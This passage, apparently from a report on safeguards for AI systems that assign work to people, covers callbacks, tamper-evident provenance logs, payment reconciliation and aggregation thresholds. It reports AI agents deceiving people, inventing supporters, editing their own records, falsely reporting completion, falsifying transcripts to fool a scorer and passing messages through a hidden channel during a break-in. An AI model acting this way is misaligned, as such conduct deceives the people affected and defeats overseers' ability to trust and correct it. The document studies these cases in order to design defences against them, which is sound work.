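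The Hong Kong police suggest several tests, including asking the person on screen to turn their head, and phoning to check when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or audio recording. The head-turning test would have exposed a recording, but it will become less useful as fakes improve. Calling a number the firm already had works no matter how good the fake is. The obvious way for a fraudster to discourage that call is to insist on secrecy, so a firm should tell its staff that nobody, including the chief financial officer and the coordinating system, can waive it.

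These cases show how a fraud can succeed when nobody calls back in time, but not how often callbacks stop fraud or how often busy staff skip them. The Hong Kong police began counting fraud cases of this technical kind in 2023 and had recorded only three by the end of May 2024.

### Checking what buyers do with exports

Governments that license exports of weapons and sensitive technology have to ask whether a buyer's stated purpose is true. A foreign buyer may be who it claims to be and have the right to place the order, but still pass the goods on or use them for something else. American officials therefore carry out end-use checks, some at the buyer's premises.

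The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers defence equipment that companies sell abroad. Its officials verify that the buyers and their proposed transactions are legitimate, and they seek "reasonable assurance" that the buyers use the equipment appropriately, according to The National Law Review. They check before granting a licence, between the licence and the shipment, and after the shipment. Checks before shipment can show that the buyer exists and would plausibly need the goods, but only a later check can show where the goods went.

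An employer can copy this timing when a job comes in parts. If a coordinating system arranges the sale of ten drums of solvent, the firm can release one, visit the customer to see how they use it, and then decide whether to release the other nine. This doesn't help with a task that does all its damage at once, such as switching off a fire alarm.

More than one-third of the American Blue Lantern cases that officials closed in fiscal year 2024 had unfavourable results, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems*. The next year the share was under one-third, according to the same law firm's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. These figures don't show how many exports are misused, because officials presumably check the buyers they already doubt, and an unfavourable result isn't proof of misuse. The fall could reflect a different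 choice of cases rather than better behaviour.

Some buyers breach their terms after passing the initial checks. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), from the congressional audit office GAO, examines equipment that the American government provided to foreign partners under agreed terms about its purpose, transfer and security. As of February 2025, the Department of Defense was tracking more than 150 incidents that may have violated those terms.

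Officers from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses a wider range of goods, verify less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong, according to the department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026). The findings in a bill before the U.S. Congress state that officers made just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, and that the bureau had only 11 of these officers abroad as of 2025. That would be about 127 checks per officer. The bureau processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024.

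The bureau doesn't always use what its officers find. In a separate audit a month earlier, Commerce OIG (2026) reported that officers had not submitted inspection evidence to their supervisors for review, and that unfavourable checks did not always lead to an investigation. A dishonest buyer therefore faces a small chance of a visit and an even smaller chance of consequences. Checking is easier for a firm than for a government, because a firm can confirm the purpose of every task in a few dangerous categories and release nothing until it has an answer.

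### A maintainer and several invented people

An AI agent has already tried to manufacture support for a harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a computer-security challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI discovered the actions on 28 July 2026 and published its account in early August.

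In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source software project. The agent invented several people to press for approval from the project's maintainer, who reviews proposed changes and decides which to accept. The maintainer refused to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

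Like the faces in the Hong Kong meeting, the invented people looked like separate voices in favour, but they all came from the requester. A reviewer can guard against this by counting only people who were in the register before the request arrived. Unlike most workers, the maintainer could also read the proposed code and judge what it would do. A courier with a sealed parcel can judge the delivery only by the label and the reason given for it.

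The incident doesn't show how often agents behave like this. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that such conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". Errors in the instructions also led agents in some runs to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, although similar behaviour occurred in runs without those errors. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But the agent deceived people without being told to, because deception served the task.

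One refusal is also weak evidence that maintainers in general would refuse. AISI concluded that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A hold built into the software would be such a barrier. It would keep the change out until someone the project already knew confirmed it, even if the maintainer was tired or the invented people were persuasive.

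### When the principal is deceived or complicit

A principal who has been deceived will still give the expected answer to an open question. Suppose the coordinating system told the director in last week's report that a sensor was faulty. When the reviewer calls, the director explains that a contractor is replacing a faulty sensor on Thursday, which matches the system's account. The reviewer should also ask how she knows the sensor is faulty. A technician showing her the fault light would count as evidence, but if she read about the fault in the system's report, the reviewer still has only the system's claim and should call the maintenance company on a number from the original contract.

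A complicit principal will lie, so the reviewer has to reach someone whose interests differ. The best person is often someone the task could hurt, such as the occupant of the house for a change of locks, or the tenant with goods in the warehouse for the alarm. The reviewer should identify this person from a lease or another record that the principal didn't provide, because the principal could name an accomplice. She should also ask the person to tell nobody about the call until the task is over, given what Wasendorf did after a bank employee told him about the NFA's form. If she can't find anyone independent who knows the purpose, a dangerous task shouldn't go ahead on the principal's word.

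### When the system also runs the channel

Calling the right phone number confirms nothing if the coordinating system answers. A firm may let the system run its switchboard, sort its email and keep its directors' diaries. The system could then keep a message from reaching a director, or reply in her name, even in a spoken conversation. Under the PCAOB's rule for electronic confirmation services, an auditor may not use a service if the audited company can override the service's protections against interception and alteration. A firm should likewise avoid any channel on which the coordinating system has administrator rights. Calling a mobile phone outside the firm's network or walking to the director's office would usually be enough.

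The director's own AI assistant shouldn't reply on her behalf either. It may run on the same model as the coordinating system, and someone could plant text that steers it. AISI reported that an agent in its tests left instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them.

### The burden on those called

If a coordinating system assigns 200 tasks a day and confirming each one takes a five-minute call, the firm will spend nearly 17 hours a day making calls, and the people it calls will spend as long answering them. They would soon approve everything without checking. Five calls a week for the most dangerous tasks would take only 25 minutes. The firm should therefore confirm only tasks that could do serious harm, and it should choose those categories itself, because a system that decides which tasks need a call can label a harmful task as routine.

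Some mismatches will be innocent, such as when the director has forgotten what she ordered. According to the bill before Congress, inconclusive or failed end-use checks can put people on watch lists by mistake. A mismatch should therefore stop the task without counting as proof that anyone did wrong.

Gig workers often can't begin the procedure. Someone who takes a job on RentAHuman.ai may not know who the principal is, so they have no number to look up. The marketplace could solve this by verifying a contact for every poster and passing the worker's question to that person, without revealing either party's details. The worker would then be relying on the marketplace, which earns money when people accept tasks. For work that involves someone's home or a dangerous substance, the worker should also be able to reach the occupant or the recipient directly, and should turn the task down if the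 poster objects to this.

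## Recording who asked for what, and why

When the reviewer phones the operations director about Thursday's fire alarm, only the two of them know what the director agreed to. If the alarm is still off at midnight and a fire breaks out, the firm will have to establish who asked for it to be turned off, what reason they gave and who approved it. A provenance log preserves these facts if nobody can alter it undetected. A reviewer can also check the log before deciding on a request, to see whether someone has already refused a differently worded version.

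### What each entry contains

The entry below records a legitimate version of the fire alarm task. The last column shows the same information in PROV, a vocabulary for describing where things came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted PROV in 2013.

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines PROV's three basic terms broadly. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a car. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. W3C's *The PROV Namespace* lists people, organisations and running software as agents, so the technician and the coordinating system are both agents in PROV.

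| Field | Entry for Thursday's task | PROV term |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The warehouse firm, through its operations director | Agent |
| Originating goal | The director's own words: "Get the faulty sensor in bay 4 replaced this week" | Entity |
| System and version | The coordinating system, release 12, with a copy of its standing instructions | Agent (the system) and entity (its instructions) |
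| Exact instruction | "Switch off the alarm in bay 4 on Thursday from 20:00 to 22:00" | Entity |
| Stated purpose | "A contractor is replacing a faulty sensor" | Entity |
| Parent job | Job 311, replacing the sensor | Activity |
| Worker | Technician 27 | Agent |
| Approvals | The site supervisor and the safety officer; the director confirmed by phone at 14:10 | Activities, each with its own agent |
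| Evidence of completion | The alarm panel's own record: off at 20:03, on at 21:41 | Entity |
| Changes | At 15:20 the system proposed midnight as the end time, and the safety officer refused | Entity (the proposal) and activity (the refusal) |

PROV also has a term for delegation, in which one agent acts for another who keeps some of the responsibility. Here the director delegates to the system, and the system to the technician. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department. It may matter a great deal that the department asked for the page, even if it doesn't matter which student published it. Similarly, an investigator will usually care more about who gave the order to switch off the alarm than about which technician did it.

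PROV has no special term for a purpose that may be false. Its closest term is "plan", the steps an agent intends to take towards a goal, but a deceptive system would conceal its real plan. The log should therefore treat the stated purpose as a claim and record who made it.

If the coordinating system filled in all ten fields, the log would contain ten claims from one source. The director should enter the goal, the messaging software should copy the instruction as it goes out, the reviewers should enter their own decisions, and the alarm panel should supply its own times. The entries arrive separately, so the software adds each as a new record under the same task number and never changes an old one.

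The entry includes a copy of the standing instructions because a model's name doesn't determine how a system will behave. A log can't serve as evidence about a system that can edit it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts and access to files, and they could edit their own instructions and memory, including daily logs that were supposedly append-only.

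### How a chain of hashes exposes an edit

A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a code. A log can use these codes to link its entries. With invented codes, it works like this:

1. The software computes the code of entry 1, which is 7f3a.
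2. It copies 7f3a into entry 2 and computes the code of the whole entry, which is c219.
3. It copies c219 into entry 3, whose own code is 04be, and continues in the same way.

If someone later changes the end time in entry 2 from 22:00 to midnight, its code will no longer be c219. Entry 3 still contains c219, so the chain breaks there. They could repair it by replacing c219 in entry 3 with the new code, but that would change entry 3's own code, so they would have to update every later entry too.

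Anyone with full control of the log could rewrite it and recalculate its codes in seconds. The firm therefore has to give the latest code every evening to somebody outside, such as its insurer. A rewritten log will then end in a different code from the one the insurer holds. The mismatch reveals that someone has changed the log but doesn't restore the original, so the firm also needs a backup.

### Certificate Transparency

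The web already uses logs of this kind to catch false website certificates. A certificate is a file in which a company called a certification authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. If an authority makes a mistake or breaks the rules, a criminal could get a certificate for a bank's website and impersonate the bank.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public logs of certificates. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but a bank can search them for certificates in its name that it never requested. According to the specification, the same method could log any kind of data, so it could also log tasks.

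Certificate Transparency arranges its hashes in a tree because a chain is slow to check. To verify an old entry in a chain, an auditor has to recompute every link from that entry to the latest. At 200 tasks a day, a year's log could have 50,000 links. In a tree, the software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, covers every entry.

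Laurie and colleagues illustrate this with seven entries. To check that the fourth entry is in the log, an auditor needs the root and three other hashes:

1. She hashes the fourth entry herself.
2. She combines the result with the hash of the third entry, which gives a hash that covers the third and fourth.
3. She combines that with the hash that covers the first and second, so the result covers the first four.
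4. She combines that with the hash that covers the last three, and compares the result with the root.

If the root computed from the entry matches the published root, the entry is in the log and nobody has altered it since the log-keeper published that root. For a log of 50,000 entries, the auditor would need at most 16 extra hashes. The proof contains no text from other entries, so a worker could check that the log includes her task without reading about her colleagues' work.

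A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. An auditor who saved the root when the log had four entries can combine it with the hash that covers the next three. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

### Witnesses against a second history

A dishonest log-keeper could keep two logs, showing the technician one that includes the alarm task and the firm's auditor one that omits it. Both logs would pass every test above, because each would be internally consistent.

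Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that readers of a log could be deceived in this way, and so regard each log as something readers have to trust. The original idea was for readers to compare the roots they had received, a process called gossip. But *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has standardised or deployed gossip for Certificate Transparency, and that the system still has no way to detect a second history. Certificate Transparency therefore shows how to prove that a log has only grown, but not how to ensure that everyone sees the same log.

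Outside witnesses can fill this gap. A witness keeps the last root it signed. When the log-keeper presents a new root, the witness asks for proof that the new log extends the old one. It signs only if the proof is valid, so it will refuse to sign a history that conflicts with one it has already signed.

Readers then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If a firm has five witnesses and requires three signatures, two conflicting histories would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to break the rules by signing both. If the firm requires four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to do so, but the log can't publish an accepted root while two witnesses are offline.

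transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 small devices that do this job, each in the care of a trusted custodian. One team, TrustFabric, stands behind all 15, so a fault in its software or a compromise of the team could affect every device at once. transparency.dev itself wants more independent organisations to run witnesses. CTng, the prototype that Kong and colleagues built, gives a similar role to 32 monitors and tolerates up to eight that are faulty or dishonest.

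A firm's witnesses could be its insurer, its auditor and a trade union. They would receive only roots, so they would learn nothing about the firm's customers or staff.

### An unaltered entry can still be false

All this protects an entry only once it is in the log. If the coordinating system lies about the sensor on Monday morning, the log will prove years later that it gave that reason then, but not that the reason was true. Witnesses can't detect the lie, because they don't examine what the entries contain. In transparency.dev's example, a witness to a log of firmware (the software built into devices) can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate.

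Recording a false statement is still useful because the system can't alter it when someone questions it later. In AISI's tests, the agent that invented supporters for its software change later edited its earlier activity to look harmless. With a witnessed log, investigators could have compared the original and edited versions.

Completion reports deserve particular suspicion. Shapira and colleagues describe several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. In another case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email program and reported that the reset was complete, without reliably checking whether the secret was gone. The researchers were looking for failures and ignored the software's security recommendations, so their study doesn't show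 how often agents make false reports in ordinary use. But it is reason enough to confirm completion from the alarm panel rather than the system.

A hash chain also can't reveal a task that was never logged, because leaving an entry out from the start doesn't break the chain the way deleting an old one does.

### Comparing two records of the same work

Finding a missing task requires a second record from someone with separate knowledge of the work. The worker knows what she did, and the payment provider knows whom it paid. Here are both records for a firm that replaces the sensor with gig workers and pays them by the task:

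| Task | Coordinating system's log | Payment provider's record |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the new sensor | Worker A, £20 | Worker A, £20 |
| Switch off the alarm in bay 4 | Worker B, £35 | Worker B, £35 |
| Replace the sensor | Worker C, £90 | Worker C, £90 |
| Switch the alarm on and test it | Worker B, £35 | Worker B, £35 |
| No entry | – | Worker D, £25 |
| Total | £180 | £205 |

The firm asks D what the £25 was for. She still has the message on her phone, with the instruction to leave the bay 4 loading door unlocked from 20:15, when the alarm was off. The people who approved Thursday's work never saw this task.

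The firm has to compare the payments one by one, because the totals can be made to match. If the system had logged £115 for replacing the sensor, both columns would have added up to £205.

To find a missing log entry, an auditor has to start from the payments and look for an entry to match each one. If she starts from the log instead, she will find a payment for each of the four entries and conclude that nothing is wrong.

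Checking a sample of payments can reveal frequent omissions from the log but will probably miss rare ones. If an auditor traces 100 random payments and finds a log entry for each, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of payments lack one. But if one payment in 5,000 went to an unlogged task, a sample of 100 would have only a 2% chance of including it. Software can easily compare every payment with the log, so the firm may as well check them all.

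Payment records don't show which tasks salaried staff were asked to do, because these workers aren't paid separately for each one. The firm has to rely on the workers' own records instead. The messaging software could send each worker a copy of every instruction, and the coordinating system would have no control over these copies. Once a week, the firm could also ask workers whether they did anything that isn't on the list of recorded tasks. Some will forget tasks, and a worker who is colluding won't report them.

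Reconciliation finds the missing task only after D has unlocked the door. Certificate Transparency suggests a way to act sooner. Its designers intend for browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate. A firm could likewise program its payment software and electronic locks to reject tasks without a log entry, and tell workers to refuse them too.

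Browsers have settled for a weaker rule, accepting a log's signed promise to add a certificate soon. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that Google allowed these promises because building a new tree once a day would have delayed each certificate by 12 hours on average. Under Chrome's rules at the time, an authority with accomplices at two logs could use a short-lived certificate that never appeared in any log. Chrome checked for broken promises afterwards, but only in a small share of connections.

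*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes making public logging part of the certificate itself. Employers can follow the same principle more easily than the web can, because their software can release a task to the worker only after writing the log entry, which takes a moment.

### Messages outside the official channels

A log can also miss instructions sent by a route nobody thought to record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents worked together. Two of the investigators were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research.

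OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so a log of their permitted messages would have been empty. But the agents found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Around 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

Some of these agents acted as coordinators. One sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. A log of only the immediate senders would not have shown this connection, so each entry needs to include the originating goal and the parent job.

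Wijk and colleagues pieced the events together from two imperfect records, the contents of the board and transcripts of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning. They checked how much the transcripts covered in the same way one traces payments back to a log, by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

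Neither record was complete. The agents also communicated in other places, and most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. About 7% of transcripts contained actions that the agent had falsified. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to judge how they had solved their tasks, and they appear to have falsified the transcripts to deceive it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the scorer and not about deceiving people. An employer that grades its coordinating system on the log may therefore encourage the system to falsify it.

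Control of the storage also mattered. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages materially, but they couldn't rule it out. If an outside witness had held earlier hashes of the messages, the investigators could have checked for changes.

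There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing. Their agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of the investigators' agents overlooked a large part of the data while drafting a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

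These conditions were unusual because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and many had tasks they couldn't complete honestly, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. A system that coordinates work in a warehouse will usually have less reason to set up a hidden channel, but it will have many places to put an unlogged instruction, such as a phone call, a calendar invitation or the notes on a delivery booking. The firm should list every program the system can use to reach a worker, block those it doesn't need, and record messages sent through the rest as they go out.

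### Signatures and agent identity

A log also has to show reliably who made each entry. Labels identifying who posted on RentAHuman.ai barely distinguished people from programs, and anyone can type a name. Shapira and colleagues, who distinguish a displayed identity from verified authority, found agents that obeyed people other than their owners.

Digital signatures are more reliable. Each party signs its entries with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Standards for giving AI agents verifiable identities are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities.

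Until common standards exist, a firm can issue the keys itself and record each system's operator, principal, and version. A separate service should hold the directors' and reviewers' keys, because a coordinating system with access to them could sign its own approvals. A valid signature, like the Minuteman code check, shows only that an instruction is authentic.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act will make some of this logging compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The law that postponed the Act's rule on double-checking biometric matches also postponed these duties, which now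 apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

The high-risk category covers systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Many coordinating systems will do one or the other. A system that only sends each task to the nearest available person may fall outside the category, even if the tasks are dangerous.

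The Act requires less than the fire alarm entry contains. Its detailed list of what to log applies only to remote biometric identification. For other systems, it doesn't specifically require a stated purpose for each task, a parent job or protection against later edits. Six months may also be too short a time to keep records, since Wasendorf hid his fraud at Peregrine for years. A firm should keep records of dangerous tasks for as long as any harm could take to be discovered.

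### Surveillance of workers

An employer can also use a record of who did each task, when, and with what result to time, rank and discipline its staff. Workers have good reason to object to this, especially when the coordinating system is their manager. A log of refusals could do even more damage, because the system could learn from it which reviewers tend to refuse and send its requests to others.

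The firm can avoid much of this conflict by logging mainly the system's behaviour, not the worker's. The alarm panel's record shows that the alarm came back on at 21:41, so the firm doesn't need the technician's location or a video of him at work. It needs the instruction, purpose and parent job for every task, but the worker's name far less often. Most entries can use a number instead, and the personnel office can keep the list matching numbers to names and open it only for an investigation. This gives little protection in a small firm, where everyone knows who the only technician is.

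The coordinating system should be able to add entries to the log but not to read past approvals and refusals. Managers shouldn't use the log to assess performance, and it should record everyone who consults it. Someone other than the managers needs to enforce these rules, perhaps the same union that acts as a witness. The AI Act will also require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

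Permanent records can also conflict with European data-protection law, which requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, because deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. The firm can avoid this by keeping names out of the chain. It combines the worker's name with a long random number, puts only the hash of the two in the log, and stores the name and number elsewhere. When the retention period ends, it deletes both. The chain remains intact, and nobody can work back from the hash to the name. If the firm hashed the name alone, anyone could hash the names of all 50 employees and see which one matched.

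The log also helps workers if they can keep signed copies of their own entries. A technician who was given a false reason to switch off an alarm could prove what the system told him, who approved the request and when he switched the alarm back on. Without a copy, he would have to rely on his employer to produce the evidence that clears him.

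## Reviewing a whole job when each task looks harmless

Even a complete and accurate log won't help a reviewer who sees only one entry from it. If each task in a job goes to a different reviewer, any number of honest people can approve every part of a harmful job.

Suppose Anna has moved house to get away from a former partner. He uses a coordinating system to arrange four errands through an online marketplace, each by a different worker:

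| Errand | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| Photograph the front of a block of flats | Someone is thinking of renting there |
| Collect the evening timetable from a sports centre | Someone wants to join a class |
| Hand Anna a bunch of flowers at the sports centre | A friend is sending a birthday present |
| Reserve a parking space near the flats | A relative is coming to stay |

Together, the errands help him learn where Anna lives and how she spends her evenings, and get close to her. A reviewer who sees only the third errand sees a birthday present, and a second reviewer would see the same thing. A two-person rule for each errand would only increase the number of people who approved the plan from four to eight. The workers would probably count as innocent agents in law, and the reviewers would know no more than the workers did.

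### Linking the tasks

The remedy is to require approval for the whole job instead of each task. The coordinating system submits the full list of tasks before sending out the first one, a reviewer approves the list, and any later addition needs a new approval. An honest system can do this easily, but a deceptive one will declare four small jobs instead of one, so the marketplace also has to look for connections between jobs itself and not rely on the parent job the system enters in the log.

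Suppose the former partner's system uses two accounts and two payment cards:

| Errand | Account | Card | Place | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | A | Flats | Monday |
| Timetable | 2 | A | Sports centre | Tuesday |
| Flowers | 1 | B | Sports centre | Thursday |
| Parking | 2 | B | Flats | Friday |

The marketplace's software could find the job in five steps:

1. It collects all tasks from the past 30 days, including those that someone refused or cancelled.
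2. It links any two tasks that share a principal (here, an account), a payer, a target or a place.
3. It follows the links from task to task, so that if the photograph shares a card with the timetable and an account with the flowers, all three belong to one group.
4. It compares the group's total with a threshold.
5. If the total reaches the threshold, it holds the unfinished tasks and shows the whole group to one reviewer.

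No column in the table connects more than two errands, but any two of the account, card and place columns together connect all four. Anna's name appears only once, so a search for tasks with the same target would find nothing.

Following every link can also group unrelated tasks, since hundreds of separate errands might involve the same busy sports centre. The software could link tasks by a shared place only if few other tasks involve it or the tasks have something else in common.

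Mehta and Deshkumar found connections of this kind in the RentAHuman.ai postings they studied, including 55 clusters of nearly identical titles. The calls to the public library came from an automated system with two API keys. Grouping the calls by target would have kept them together, while grouping them by key might have split them in two.

### How banks add up cash

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer could avoid a report by splitting a deposit into smaller ones, so in 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up related transactions, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, exceeds $10,000 in one business day. Transactions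 at all the bank's domestic branches are counted together, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day.

Using several accounts doesn't get around the rule. In one ruling, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, considers cash deposits into a customer's three accounts, one of them for a wholesale food business. The legal test is whether the bank knows that the deposits are by or for one person. A marketplace needs a stricter test, because it will rarely know that two accounts belong to the same principal unless it looks for links.

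Banks add up transactions both by the person who hands over the cash and by the person who benefits. These roughly correspond to the worker and the principal. The distinction matters for AI-directed work because a coordinating system can hire a new worker for every task. In Anna's case, adding up by worker would show four workers with one errand each.

A daily total also misses anyone who spreads transactions over several days. A 1988 ruling in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 103—Administrative Rulings* describes a customer who came to a bank every day and bought between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's cheques with cash. The purchases never passed $10,000 in a day, and the customer tried to use different tellers, but one teller still noticed.

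The law therefore also makes deliberate splitting, known as structuring, a crime. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Structuring can involve any amount and be spread across several banks, days and people, as long as the purpose is to evade the report. The money doesn't have to come from crime.

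Purpose is hard to judge from the transactions alone. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from a council of American bank regulators, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. It tells banks to look at the account's history and the customer's circumstances before concluding that this is structuring.

The adding-up rule suits AI-directed work better than the offence does. A bank customer who keeps depositing just under $10,000 is doing something slightly odd, but a coordinating system splits almost every job because its function is to divide work among people. Splitting is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, and a reviewer should judge what the tasks add up to. A marketplace could still close the account of any principal who divided a job to avoid review, but it would have the same trouble proving intent.

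### Choosing a threshold

A bank can add up dollars, but a photograph and a bunch of flowers have no common unit. The organisation has to decide what to count for each kind of harm it wants to prevent. These are suggestions, not established practice:

| Possible harm | What to add up across linked tasks |
|---|---|
| Misuse of a dangerous substance | The total quantity going to one buyer or address |
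| Fraud | The total paid to one recipient |
| Break-in | The locks, codes and alarms affected at one building |
| Stalking | How many of these the tasks cover: a home, someone's routine, a named private person |

With a stalking threshold of two, the software would trigger a review on Tuesday, after the photograph and the timetable, but it would also flag many people who are just moving to the area. With a threshold of three, the review would start on Thursday, when the system requested a flower delivery to Anna. The marketplace could still stop the delivery and the parking reservation, but it couldn't undo the first two errands. A whole-job review has to start before the harm is complete, unlike a bank's report of a total, which can be made after the bank has taken the cash.

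The American rules show how a threshold can vary with risk. From 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, money-transfer and similar businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. A marketplace could similarly use a lower threshold for tasks at homes, schools and women's refuges.

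Trusting familiar customers more would be riskier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the department was working on higher thresholds that reflect how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. This could spare small banks a lot of paperwork. But a coordinating system could cheaply order harmless errands for six months to earn a higher threshold, so an account's age should count for little when a task involves a private person or a dangerous substance.

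A threshold that is too low creates more reviews than anyone can read. GAO found that financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3% of them in 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year GAO studied. Investigators can search old reports when they need them, so an unread report isn't necessarily wasted, but a review meant to stop a harmful job has to be read before the work starts.

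Grouping too many tasks together also makes the result hard to use. One large bank told GAO about reports that named more than 750 parties, and officials at two federal agencies said that large reports may combine unrelated transactions, making the money hard to trace. A reviewer who receives 300 loosely connected errands will probably miss the four that concern Anna. If the software often produces groups that large, the marketplace should tighten the rules for linking tasks.

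The organisation has to record even the tasks that fall below its threshold for review. Some banks that GAO interviewed record who hands over the cash for every transaction and others do so from $500, but three large banks do so only above $10,000. Those three would struggle to spot one person making several smaller deposits for different account holders.

### What the reviewer looks for

The reviewer should see who is paying, whom the tasks concern, and the exact instructions for all the linked tasks in chronological order, rather than the coordinating system's summary of them. She can then ask what the principal will know, possess or be able to enter once every worker has finished. In Anna's case, the principal will know where she lives and what her routine is.

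A friend planning a surprise party might order the same four errands. Seeing the whole job gives the reviewer reason to ask about its purpose, but she still has to confirm the answer through a separate channel. She should ask Anna whether she is happy for someone to collect this information, and shouldn't pass Anna's answer or contact details to the principal. This may spoil a few surprises, but preventing a stalker from using the marketplace matters much more.

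### Seven rules on RentAHuman.ai

Most screening is simpler than this and looks at one posting at a time. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules and ran them on their 303 postings. The rules looked for:

- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords
- contact or payment outside the site
- help with login codes
- demands for confidentiality or impersonation
- many places at a low price
- paid following on social media

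At least one rule flagged 52 of the postings. The researchers counted 51 of these as abuse and one as a false positive.

This shows that a site could catch crude abuse with little effort, but the test probably overstates how well the rules work. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the postings and then tested them on the same postings, so nobody knows how well they would work on new ones. The rules also affected the labels slightly. When they flagged two postings that one researcher had considered borderline, the two researchers reviewed the postings again and decided that both were relevant to security.

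The paper's counts don't agree either. Its six classes of abuse contain 35 postings in total, but its table of rules shows 51 cases of abuse. If the lower figure is right, at least 17 of the 52 flags, about one in three, were false alarms. Until the researchers explain the difference, a marketplace shouldn't plan on a false-positive rate close to zero.

Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request, keep all messages on the site, or split up a posting with many places. Someone who wants 100 email accounts could publish 20 postings for five accounts each, much as a bank customer splits a deposit. Adding up the places across all of a principal's or payer's postings would defeat this. It wouldn't help with the errands around Anna, which contain no suspicious words and need only one worker each.

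None of the seven rules specifically targets reconnaissance, the largest class, with 12 postings. The researchers say the rules caught every posting they considered relevant to security, so the rules presumably caught the library calls through some other feature, such as the outside address for sending in results. A version of that job that collected the answers through the site itself might have passed.

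### When secrecy protects people

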